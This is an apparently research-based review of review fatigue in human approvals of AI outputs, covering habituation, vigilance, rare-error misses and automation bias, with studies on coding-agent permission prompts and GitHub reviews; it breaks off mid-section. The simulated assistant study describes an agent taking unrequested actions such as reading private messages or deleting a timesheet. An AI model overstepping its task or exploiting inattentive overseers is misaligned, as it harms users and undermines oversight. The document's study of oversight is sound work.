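# Review fatigue in routine approvals of AI decisions, and how to test for it and counter it

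## What human approval of AI decisions is for, and why repetition weakens it

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's proposed decisions or actions before they take effect, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several older practices. The idea of a person who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from autonomous weapons. Machine-learning engineers added the use of human feedback to train the system further.

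An approval step should stop wrong outputs before they do damage and make a named person responsible for the outputs that are approved. A reviewer who approves carelessly still takes on that responsibility but doesn't stop any wrong outputs. Better testing before release would not remove the need for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps of a task on its own), so somebody has to judge the actions as they come.

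A low-friction approval is one that takes a single click or a few seconds and requires no reason. In software, a developer presses a key to let a coding agent run a command, and the agent moves on to its next request. In claims handling, an AI system reads a claim for water damage and recommends a payment, and the handler clicks "approve". In medicine, a prescribing program warns that two drugs interact, and the doctor closes the warning and keeps the order. In the medical case the software is checking the human's decision rather than the reverse, but the doctor is in much the same position as the developer and the handler, because clearing the screen is quicker than considering what it shows.

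Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. The broader term "review fatigue" means that a reviewer checks less closely as approvals accumulate, whatever the cause. Researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who approve AI outputs, but psychologists have studied the likely causes for decades, and tiredness is only one of them.

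### The measures, and an invented claims office

A reviewer who does not approve a recommendation can override it, which means rejecting or changing what the AI proposed, or can escalate it, which means passing it to someone with the authority to decide. Three rates describe how well this works:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer stops.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops.
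- The approval rate is the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer lets through.

Now take an invented claims office. It has 10 reviewers, each of whom handles 100 AI recommendations a day on 200 working days a year. That makes 200,000 decisions a year. Suppose 1% of the recommendations, or 2,000, are wrong. The number of errors that get past the reviewers is then

errors passed = decisions × share wrong × (1 − catch rate).

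At a catch rate of 50%, 1,000 errors pass. At 10%, 1,800 pass. The office pays for the same ten people in both cases.

It is hard to tell from the approval rate which case the office is in. Reviewers who made no mistakes would approve 99% of recommendations, but reviewers who rejected 2,000 recommendations at random would have the same approval rate and catch about 20 of the errors.

Each reviewer sees 200 wrong recommendations a year, or an average of one a day. If the errors occur at random, the chance that a day's 100 recommendations contain none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A reviewer who checks everything carefully therefore finds no errors on more than a third of days.

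### Prompts that keep coming back

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that is repeated unchanged. Much of the direct evidence comes from computer security warnings. Temple University's Fox School (2017) describes a study in which volunteers saw warnings over five days while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Neural activity fell with repetition for warnings that always looked the same, but not for warnings whose appearance changed.

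A field experiment tested whether this carries over to behaviour by showing participants permission warnings as they downloaded Android apps over three weeks. *Tuning out security warnings*, from Temple University's Fox School, reports that by the end only 55% of the people who saw unchanging warnings still behaved securely, compared with nearly 80% of those who saw varying ones. Varying the warnings preserved much of the secure behaviour, but not all of it.

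People ignore some prompts far more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty secure connections. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reported that they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty secure connections. These are overall rates, not trends, so they don't show the effect of repetition. Browser users also presumably see malware warnings only now and then, while the claims reviewer sees a hundred approval screens a day.

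Hospitals and clinics come closer to that volume. Doctors there have complained of "alert fatigue" for years, and earlier studies found that they dismiss between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their prescribing and record systems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the phrase covers two ideas. One is overload, in which the clinician gets too much information, too little of it useful, to sort through in the time available. The other is desensitisation, in which each alert loses force as the clinician gets used to it. Because the two call for different remedies, the researchers compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders (a vaccine is due, a test is overdue) and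 326,000 drug alerts.

The results favored overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they typically received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder dismissed its repeats 88% of the time. Workload, measured in patients or visits per year, made no detectable difference.

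To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders month by month. Only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, showed an early peak and then a decline, most likely because patients late in the season had already had the injection elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample. The paper also cites a randomised study that did find desensitisation, with doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

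The study compared clinicians without changing their alerts, so those who received more reminders may also have differed in other ways. The researchers also could not tell a sensible dismissal from a careless one. For the claims office, the results still suggest that the age of the approval screen may matter less than how many prompts arrive together and how many of them contain nothing new.

### Long spells of watching

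The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during a long spell of watching for rare events. In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Their detection dropped after about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the task, or feedback on performance restored it, but urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

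A watcher can miss more targets for two quite different reasons, and the distinction matters for everything that follows. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance around 1960, assumes that each item gives the watcher some amount of evidence and that the watcher reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the evidence for targets and for non-targets lies:

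d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding score on a normal curve.

Suppose the claims reviewers start with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 and 1,980 needless stops a year. Their catch rate then falls to 10%. If only the criterion has moved, d′ is still 2.3 and the false-alarm rate must have dropped to about 0.015%, or some 30 needless stops a year. The reviewers can still tell a bad recommendation from a good one and have become very reluctant to act on it. If instead the false-alarm rate is still 1%, d′ has fallen to about 1.0, and they have partly lost the ability to tell. (The formula assumes that both kinds of evidence vary equally. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that this fails for X-ray images,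 so treat the figures as an illustration.)

Researchers still dispute whether people on a long watch become stricter or lose sensitivity. Reviews in the 1970s found that watchers almost always become stricter and only sometimes lose sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found that lost sensitivity was common. They note that later work has challenged this, partly because a person who stops looking for a while produces fewer catches and fewer false alarms, which looks like a mixture of both effects in the data. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports a similar argument, that much of the decline reflects effort and motivation.

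Airport screening is a better test than laboratory clock experiments because it is real work. European rules normally limit airport security screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. According to Buser, the limit probably comes from the old vigilance experiments, not from research on baggage. Airports measure catch rates by projecting images of fictional weapons onto real bags, which produces a good deal of field data.

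- At one airport where earlier researchers worked, screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates the catch rate held steady.
- Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months while 19 others kept to roughly 20 minutes. The averages were practically identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the long sessions the catch rate fell over time only when the load was high.
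- Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had the largest sample, with 1,482 screeners and 642,035 planted images. They found a decline within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes, steeper under high load, but small next to the differences between one screener and another.

Simulated screening gives mixed results too. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners worked through 1,000 images over four hours. Both detections and false alarms fell, which suggests that the screeners adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. A one-hour experiment described in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) found no fall in detection, with or without breaks, although the screeners without breaks reported more stress. Those screeners knew they were in a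 test. The field study by Buser and colleagues has a different weakness, because its screeners could stop whenever they felt tired.

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from breast cancer screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Their cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive women, which took most of them more than two hours. Over the same stretch, their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders, so the researchers could rule out the possibility that these changes arose because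 harder cases came first. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, found a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases, alongside a 19% drop in false alarms.

People sped up and said "nothing here" more often, whereas exhausted people should slow down or make more errors of every kind. Buser and colleagues therefore favour the dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people search for less time to conserve their mental resources before those run out. If they are right, time on task matters most when each item demands effort and the next one is already waiting.

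A vigilance decrement may matter where people supervise an agent for hours, but it poorly explains why the claims office's catch rate falls from 50% to 10% over months. A reviewer there who spends five seconds on each of the day's 100 approvals finishes in a little over eight minutes. Even at the busy screener's pace of 5.4 items a minute, the queue takes less than 19 minutes.

### Errors that hardly ever come

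People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in laboratory visual search in 2005. It differs from the vigilance decrement because the targets are not fleeting. Searchers miss more even when they can look at each image for as long as they like.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with confirmed or visible cancers, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the queue only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in their normal work, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the session. All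 six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so the signs of those seven were visible.

The comparison isn't clean, because one reading took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory where everybody knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should have been higher with what looked like real patients, which would push the result the other way. That seems right, though their numbers are small. A more awkward finding from the laboratory is that searchers who could correct their last response caught mistakes they had made by answering too fast. This suggests that some misses are hasty responses, which is quite hopeful for approval screens, since an undo button is easy to add.

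An overall error rate of 1% can include kinds of error that are much rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a search game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The claims office's 2,000 errors will also be of many kinds. If one kind, such as a misread exclusion clause, appears in 0.1% of recommendations, each reviewer sees it about once every ten working days, and the office may catch a far smaller share of these errors than of its errors overall.

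### Trust in the machine, and lost skill

The points so far apply whether a person or a machine wrote the recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation complacency is the related tendency to stop watching a system closely because it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues add anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Low-friction approval screens nearly always show the recommendation first.

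Buser and colleagues cite experiments by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, one of them on the control of unmanned aircraft, in which people relied more on automation when they were busier. Bankers worry about this reliance too. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, more than chose any other answer. The survey did not measure how many errors people missed.

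Automation bias and the prevalence effect are hard to separate in ordinary work, because a reliable machine is by definition one that rarely makes errors. An experiment could separate them by giving all reviewers the same recommendations, with errors in 1% of them, and telling half the reviewers that a colleague prepared the file and the other half that a machine did. If reviewers miss errors only because errors are rare, both groups should catch the same share. If automation bias also plays a part, the group that believes a machine did the work should catch fewer.

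Over a longer period the reviewer may also lose the knowledge that checking requires. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983 under the name "ironies of automation", and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and the less the operator knows about the current situation. Yet people still expect the operator to step in when the system fails, which is when the work demands the most skill. A claims handler who assessed claims by hand for ten years will have lost some of that experience after five years of approving the AI system's decisions, and a colleague who joined after the system arrived never had it.

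Bainbridge made an argument rather than running an experiment, and so gave no rate at which skill declines. Unlike the other causes, lost skill may lead reviewers to approve wrong recommendations even when they check every one with full attention.

### Pressure to clear the queue

Reviewers also face pressure from managers and backlogs. Latscha and colleagues cite earlier field research in which screeners inspected bags faster when passenger queues were long. In their own data, the same screeners worked some sessions at the checkpoint, amid noise and impatient passengers, and others in a quiet remote room. In the remote room their catch rate was 1.14 percentage points higher, which meant 8.7% fewer missed threats, and they looked about 0.6 seconds longer at the images in which they missed a threat. The rooms differed in noise as well as in pressure, so the difference can't be attributed to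 pressure alone.

In offices, the pressure comes from targets and incentives. "Misalignment of incentives" was the second most common answer in the bank survey, at 27%, and a consultant at the firm that ran it told American Banker that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also named time pressure, along with bad timing. Doctors tend to quickly dismiss an alert that fires just as they open a chart for some other purpose. However, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients and visits per year accepted alerts as often as anyone else, though a yearly total is a crude measure of pressure and doesn't show how rushed a clinician was on a given afternoon.

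### What each cause predicts

If these causes are distinct, each should respond to some changes and not to others.

| Cause | Checking should recover with | Checking should not recover with |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A prompt that looks different, or time away from the prompt | A short rest before more of the same prompts |
| Vigilance decrement | A break, an interruption or feedback | Appeals to concentrate |
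| Prevalence effect | More frequent errors in the queue | Rest |
| Automation bias | Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer | Rest |
| Loss of skill | Practice at deciding cases unaided | Rest, or a better screen |
| Queue pressure | Fewer cases, or more time for each | A break during which the backlog grows |

Breaks and rotation are useful, but rest should help only with tiredness and, to some extent, habituation. In the research on security warnings, people's attention recovered at least partly between workdays when they saw no warnings, so a long enough absence has some effect. Breaks also affected the mammogram readers' criterion. After a pause of 20 minutes or more, their recall rate rose again to about 4.7%, slightly below the 5% at which they began a working day. Their detection of cancer had not fallen, so breaks could not restore it.

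The timing of a decline therefore helps to identify its cause. If the claims office catches more errors at nine in the morning than at four in the afternoon, and recovers overnight, tiredness is a fair guess. A catch rate that falls from one month to the next at every hour of the day points to trust, habituation or lost skill. If the catch rate was low from the first week, the rarity of errors or the queue is a more likely cause. In practice several of these causes will operate together, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes to a decline in any one workplace.

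### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer can respond in these ways without being foolish. Evans and colleagues call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, because a person who reports very unlikely things at every faint sign will usually be wrong. Habituation is also reasonable, according to an article from Temple University's Fox School, because a brain has no reason to give its full resources to everything. The clinicians' behaviour may reflect what Ancker and colleagues call probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. If so, the clinicians ignore most alerts because they have correctly learned that most are useless.

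The claims office can estimate whether careful checks are worth their cost. Suppose a careful check takes four minutes and never misses an error. One reviewer's 100 checks then take six hours and 40 minutes and find one error on average. If a typical error is a small overpayment, the office spends nearly a day's wages to recover a smaller sum, and a lighter check is the better policy. If a typical error denies cover to a seriously ill claimant, finding it is well worth the wages.

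The person who decides how carefully to check usually bears the effort of checking, while a missed error harms the claimant or the company. A level of checking that makes sense for the reviewer can therefore be too low for everyone else. A low average error rate can also mislead. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that reviewers tune out during long runs of correct output, even where a single one-in-10,000 error would be very expensive for the bank.

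Reviewers can reasonably relax only while the system stays as reliable as it was, and the errors they catch are often the main evidence of whether it has. At a 50% catch rate, the claims office finds 1,000 of the AI's 2,000 errors a year. If the catch rate falls to 10% while a faulty update doubles the AI's error rate to 2%, the office finds 400 of 4,000. The system then appears to have improved, although the number of errors missed each year has risen from 1,000 to 3,600.

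## Studies of people approving AI outputs

To show that checking weakens with repetition, researchers have to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch both early and late in their reviewing, using errors that are equally hard to spot. Few studies of people who approve AI outputs do this. Some follow the same reviewers for months and count their approvals, but don't identify which of the approved outputs were wrong. Others plant errors and measure the share caught only once, which can show that checking is poor but not whether it has declined. An organisation needs to know whether its reviewers' checking has declined or was always poor, because rest and rotation can't raise it above its original level.

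### One dangerous command among safe ones

The most direct evidence of a decline comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving subscribers to an "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous) makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran before the change.

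Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

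Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. With this many testers, sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

The testers' catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Most other studies lack this kind of measurement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing people who saw it early with people who saw it late. That comparison is fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

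Anthropic says that the switch came "partway through each session" but does not say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the late group may have been unusual from the start. Testers who click without reading get through more prompts in an hour than those who read them all, so they would be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Their catch rate would be low even if nobody's attention had declined. Random timing would help but not fully solve this, because only testers with long sessions could see the command that late. A fair comparison would include only testers whose sessions ran past 50 prompts, and set those who happened to get the command early against those who got it late. Anthropic has not published that comparison or the number of testers in each group.

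Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap. Even if only 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, which would mean five stopped it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, still well below 17%.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A paid tester in a practice environment has less reason to read commands than a developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine, and some testers may have guessed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the 13.6% could be too low or too high for developers working on their own projects.

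Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. Without this false-alarm rate, readers cannot calculate d′, so they cannot tell whether the late testers had stopped reading or had only become more reluctant to say no. The company has a commercial interest in the result because the experiment supports the new default in a product it sells. Anthropic was more cautious about the comparison in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

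### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. An earlier article put the rate at 93%, but the increase doesn't show that users check less, because the users and the mix of prompts may have changed.

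The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when they have an opinion about what it shows them. But the two rates measure rather different decisions. A user may reject a sound plan because it isn't what they wanted, which is seldom a reason to reject a command in the middle of an agreed task.

*SWE-chat* (2026) analyzed real sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in only about 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, mostly by asking for corrections once the agent had finished. Users may therefore do some of the checking they skip during individual approvals later, when they have a result to look at. Checking later works well enough for a badly written function, which the user can replace, but it doesn't help if the agent has deleted a database.

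Approval rates such as the 97% figure also leave out everyone who has stopped the prompts from appearing, including people who found them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

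### Seven months of code review on GitHub

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed individual reviewers for much longer. They used records from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss shared code. An AI agent submits a proposed change there, called a pull request, and a human reviewer approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. The researchers selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, and put each person's reviews in order.

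When they divided these sequences into tenths, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rise was uneven and peaked in the last tenth, so comparing the first and last tenths probably overstates the trend. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

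Even at the end, most reviews were not approvals. Code review on GitHub is slower and more deliberate than clicking through permission prompts, and reviewers there have every opportunity to object, so a badly designed button can't be the only cause of the drift.

Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code). The average fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words in the comments fell by more than a quarter. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

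Yu and colleagues then checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. They collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that humans had written for the same repositories, and found 728 reviewers who had also reviewed agents' code. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agents' code and 37.8% of reviews of human code were approvals. By June the approval rate for human code had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. General leniency is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in approvals of agents' code. However, the comparison uses monthly totals rather than following the same reviewers over time, because only 26 reviewers had enough reviews in both periods for a proper paired test.

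Approval rose clearly for only one agent, GitHub Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points between reviewers' early and late reviews (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the estimates were smaller and the intervals included zero. Among reviewers who dealt with more than one agent, approval rose by about nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. However, these groups are small, and all of the agents may have improved.

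### Justified trust, workload or habituation?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have had too much to review and approved more to clear the backlog. Or they may have become used to seeing acceptable code and stopped checking it carefully. The researchers favour the third explanation, habituation, and think a growing workload made it worse.

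The evidence that workload led to the extra approvals is a rise in the median time between a pull request and its review, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was presumably spent in a queue, not on reading, and a change in when the agents submitted their code could also have lengthened it. If backlogs caused the extra approvals, the reviewers whose waits grew most should also have had the largest increases in approval rate, but the correlation was only 0.08, well within what chance would produce. A backlog should also have made reviewers rush through human-written code and approve more of it, but the approval rate for that code fell. Workload may have contributed to the extra approvals, but it explains little by itself.

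Justified trust is harder to rule out as an explanation. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve better code more often. Yu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that justified trust is the full explanation.

The agents' pull requests did not shrink, so smaller changes do not explain why reviewers approved more. But the changes may have contained fewer mistakes at the same length, which could explain the increase.

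The researchers also fitted a model to each reviewer's record, with the number of reviews done so far and the date as predictors. Experience predicted more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while the date had almost no effect on average. If the extra approvals came only from agents improving over the year, the date should have had an effect. However, the median reviewer did only 17 reviews, and each person's experience rises with the date, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also learn which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those. In that case the code would improve with the reviewer's experience, and the extra approvals would be deserved.

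Their main argument is that the drop in comments points to less inspection. They reason that reviewers who merely trusted the code more would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. But a comment usually records an objection, so a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may write nothing.

The rise in approvals could explain nearly all of the decline in inline comments. If approvals never carried inline comments and other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the earliest tenth, where 72.1% of reviews were not approvals, would have 1.01 comments per review, which matches the observed figure. The latest tenth, where 57.6% were not approvals, would have 0.81, compared with an observed 0.79. The first assumption is too extreme, because some approvals surely do carry comments. But if the rise in approvals does explain the decline, the decline is not further evidence of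 how closely people read.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation in the review of AI code, found only partial support for it. The approval rate showed a steady trend, which is consistent with habituation, but the study did not find the expected deterioration in the language of reviewers' comments.

None of these records includes the number of bad changes that reviewers approved, which is needed to settle the question. Suppose that in one year the claims office's reviewers stop 2,980 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong and 1,980 are correct. The next year they stop half as many of each, and the approval rate rises from 98.5% to 99.3%. If the AI's error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, reviewers still catch 50% of errors, and the number they miss has dropped from 1,000 to 500. If the error rate is still 1%, they now catch 25% of errors and miss 1,500. The numbers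 of approvals and overrides are the same in both cases.

Justified trust and habituation also overlap, because people with good reason to trust a system will check it less and so miss more of the errors that remain. But justified trust changes with the evidence. A reviewer who has it should check more closely after a failure, after an update or when the agent takes on an unfamiliar kind of task, while a habituated reviewer would carry on as before. Seven months of approvals can't show which kind of reviewer GitHub has, but an organisation could find out by comparing the share of errors its reviewers catch before and after a known change in the AI's reliability.

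Claude Code's usage data leave the same question open. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Growing trust is an obvious reason, but whether it is justified depends on what the agent did in those sessions.

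### How users explain it themselves

Interviews and surveys can't measure a catch rate, but they can show whether people recognise either explanation in their own behaviour. Many recognise both.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful with them over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said there were too many requests to go through. In the survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted.

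The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also think the 33.6% is probably too low, since people seldom like to report their own carelessness. The figure does refer to a change over time, so it is evidence of decline, though only from memory.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Most of the reasons were practical, such as being in a hurry, having little at stake or having seen the AI do well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. This participant had good reason to trust the AI but had also stopped paying attention, and so would no longer notice if its work got worse.

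Some of the 12 interviewees knew at the time that they were checking less, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. One user, for example, resolved to verify more after the AI cited an article that did not exist. People can't describe lapses they never discovered, so interviews probably make reduced checking look more deliberate than it is.

### Weak checking from the start

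Several experiments found that people miss many AI errors within their first few decisions, before fatigue or habituation has had much time to develop.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions in the simulation, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on each action individually approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

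Part of that figure is debatable because it includes calling the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Thirty of the 34 allowed the call, and without it the approval rate falls to 32%. Even so, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read their bank transactions. The study can't show whether they would have refused more of these actions at the start of a longer day.

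In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to office work. They showed each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. The workers had to accept the figure or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had prepared all the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

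The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Errors made up at least four of the ten figures, so rarity can't explain the misses. The workers probably didn't know enough to recognise these errors. In the claims office, a handler who has never learned how a flood exclusion works would have the same difficulty from the first day, however long they had been reviewing claims.

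Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to type in the right number whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. These workers marked fewer figures, so they caught fewer wrong ones and also rejected fewer correct ones, as people do when their criterion becomes stricter. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step and 66% without it). Many approval screens also make rejecting more work than approving, because they ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though it was only 75 pence.

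In the same experiment, the first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. Reviewers who based their trust on the evidence should have become more suspicious after three errors in a row. But nobody told the workers how they had done, so those who overlooked the early errors had no reason for suspicion.

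A person's general opinion of AI mattered more. Workers who were sceptical of AI and automation in an earlier survey caught more errors than those who liked them, but also rejected more correct figures. This result covers fewer than half the workers, because the rest had not taken the survey.

The experiment offers no evidence of decline over time. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others, but the same three tables always came first, so the difference could be due to the tables themselves or to people getting faster as they learned the task. The other seven came in a random order that the software did not record, so the fourth table cannot be compared with the tenth. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear.

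Labelling work as AI-generated can influence how people check it, even when the error is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked five out of ten, with a list beside it showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair mark eight, and others saw only one, which made it two. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

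The two groups differed only in who they thought had given the mark, so the prevalence effect can't account for any difference in their marks. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away, a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened the gap from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

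The teachers deferred to the AI only when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues think that harshness made the AI seem competent. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, and gave those ratings only after choosing a mark. The larger failure was that teachers corrected too little, which had little to do with AI. The original mark was three points from the fair one, and even teachers correcting a colleague left an average gap of almost 1.5 points, although they had the right answers in front of them. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment shows how people respond to a single error, but not how they respond after many.

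Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study that gives more direct evidence of how checking fails. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent error that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

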